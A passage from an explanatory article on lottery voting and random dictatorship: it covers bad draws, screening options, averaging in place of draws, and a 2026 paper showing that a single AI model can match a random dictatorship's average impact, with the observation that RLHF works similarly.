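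Opponents object that the same proportionality applies to candidates whom almost everyone considers dangerous. A candidate with 1% support has a 1% chance of winning. If a country chose its president this way, and such a candidate stood every time, there would be a 22% chance of at least one winning in 25 elections. A president who starts a war or dismantles the courts may do damage that later draws can't undo. Gibbard himself wrote that such a method "leaves too much to chance".

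The objection is weaker for a large legislature. In a 50-seat assembly, a party with 1% of the vote has a 40% chance of winning at least one seat, but its chance of winning a majority is about 1 in 10³⁸. Luck still matters when support is closely divided. A party with 55% of the vote in every district fails to win a majority about 18% of the time in a 100-seat assembly and about 2.5% of the time in a 400-seat assembly.

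A reader of the blog post objected that strategic voting is a minor problem compared with the difficulty of gathering information and organising. The reader argued that this difficulty already lets an elite control elections, and that lottery voting would not change that.

One reply to the worry about bad draws is to use the method only for small, recurring decisions, but even then luck takes time to even out. If a club draws a new order every week for a year, a meeting time with weight 1/5 comes up about ten times on average, but anything from five to sixteen would be normal. A club that computes the weights first can instead schedule ten or eleven meetings at that time.

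Another is to screen the options before the draw. If the organisers exclude options by fixed criteria, such as cost or legality, voters still have no reason to lie about those that remain. But the guarantee of 1/n then applies only to voters who like at least one of the remaining options, and whoever sets the criteria gains power over the result.

Screening based on the ballots themselves creates a further problem, because it can reward dishonest voting. Suppose the organisers draw only from ballots whose first choice is shared by at least one other voter. Eight of ten voters rank a first, one ranks b first, and the last ranks c first, b second and a third. If the last voter is honest, a wins for certain. If this voter ranks b first instead, b has a 1/5 chance of winning. By Gibbard's theorem, the screened rule cannot be strategyproof, because it still elects a unanimous favourite but is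 no longer a random dictatorship.

On approval ballots, CUT can still work with such a threshold. Suppose the organisers exclude every outcome with fewer than ten supporters, ignore voters who like none of the remaining outcomes, and apply CUT to the remaining voters and outcomes. Hiding a liked outcome can only make its exclusion more likely, and claiming to like a disliked one can only help that outcome. By the earlier argument for CUT, voters therefore still can't gain by lying. Any group of ten or more voters with a common liked outcome also keeps its members' shares on outcomes they like. Smaller groups can lose all of their shares, because the threshold excludes fringe options.

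The most complete reply is to divide the budget instead of drawing a winner, where possible, because an option with 1% support then receives only 1% of the money. But a presidency can't be divided among candidates, and 1% of the cost of a concert hall may buy nothing useful. Aziz and colleagues observe in their 2024 paper that when a group elects a single winner, it seems desirable to use as little chance as possible, so that the result depends on the voters' preferences, whereas fairness in a budget means spreading the money.

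### Replacing the draw with an average

An average can replace some random draws. Under the single transferable vote, a candidate who receives more votes than needed passes the surplus on to other candidates. When a candidate needed 1,000 votes and had 1,200, for example, Australian officials used to pick 200 of the ballots at random and transfer those. Critics objected that a recount could not reproduce the result. Australia now transfers all 1,200 ballots at one-sixth of their value, which has the same expected effect without the randomness.

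An average can also give people a reason to lie when a draw would not. Suppose two people share a thermostat, and their ideal temperatures are 18 and 22 degrees. If a coin decides whose choice to follow, neither gains by lying. If the thermostat uses the average, the second person can claim to want 26 degrees and get 22. The lie helps because that person's utility peaks at 22. A linear utility function has no such peak between the extremes.

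*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to choosing how an AI model should behave. In the paper, the model repeatedly chooses between two options. Each option has numerical features, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. The model has its own feature weights, and the larger the difference between the two options' weighted sums, the more likely it is to choose the option with the higher sum.

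They summarise a model by its impact. For each choice the model will face, this takes the difference between the two options' features and multiplies it by the probability of choosing the first option, minus 1/2. The impact ψ is the average of these products over all choices. If θᵢ is the list of person i's feature weights, that person's welfare, compared with a coin toss between the options, is

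Uᵢ = θᵢ · ψ,

the sum of each weight times the matching entry of the impact.

A random dictatorship would draw a person and use that person's ideal model. Since welfare is linear in the impact, everyone's expected welfare depends only on the average of people's ideal impacts, weighted by their chances of being drawn. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model with fixed weights can match this average impact exactly or come as close to it as desired. An exact match is impossible when, for example, everyone agrees on every choice, because the model would have to choose with certainty, which requires infinitely large weights. The single model still answers at random, and it matches the draw on average over all choices, but not necessarily on each one.

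The method averages people's ideal impacts, not their preferences. Suppose one person prefers option A with strength 1 and another prefers B with strength 3. A model based on their average preference always chooses B, so the first person can gain by claiming a strength of 10. Averaging the ideal impacts gives each option probability 1/2, however strongly either person claims to feel. Nobody gains by lying, provided the organisers fix each person's weight in the average before anyone reports their preferences.

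Gibbard's theorem does not apply here because linear utilities allow fewer kinds of preferences than the theorem covers. Other rules are therefore also strategyproof, including one that decides each choice by a separate majority vote.

A random dictatorship can produce low total welfare because it ignores strength of feeling. Suppose 99 people prefer A with strength 1, and one person prefers B with strength 1,000. Always choosing B would give a total welfare of 450.5, but a random dictatorship chooses A 99% of the time, for an average total of about −441, which is worse than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total, whatever chances the organisers give people. The factor of 3 from the metric version of distortion does not apply here, because nothing limits how much more strongly one person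 feels than another.

The loss was limited on four sets of real choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and answers from language models. In these data, small groups with very strong preferences did not generally face large majorities with weak opposing ones. Some of the 2,387 people who compared language model answers were still worse off than under a coin toss, and the same was true under the model that maximised total welfare. The results assume that utilities are linear in the chosen features and that the organisers know roughly which choices the model will face.

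Developers may already be using something close to a random dictatorship. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a model on people's comparisons of its answers, usually pools the comparisons regardless of who made them. If the questions in training resemble those in use, the model has the same average impact as one that answers each question by asking a randomly chosen labeller. This procedure is a random dictatorship when labellers always pick the answer they prefer and each labeller's share of the labels is the same for every question. Each labeller's weight is then their share of the labels, so whoever recruits the labellers and assigns their work also sets these weights.
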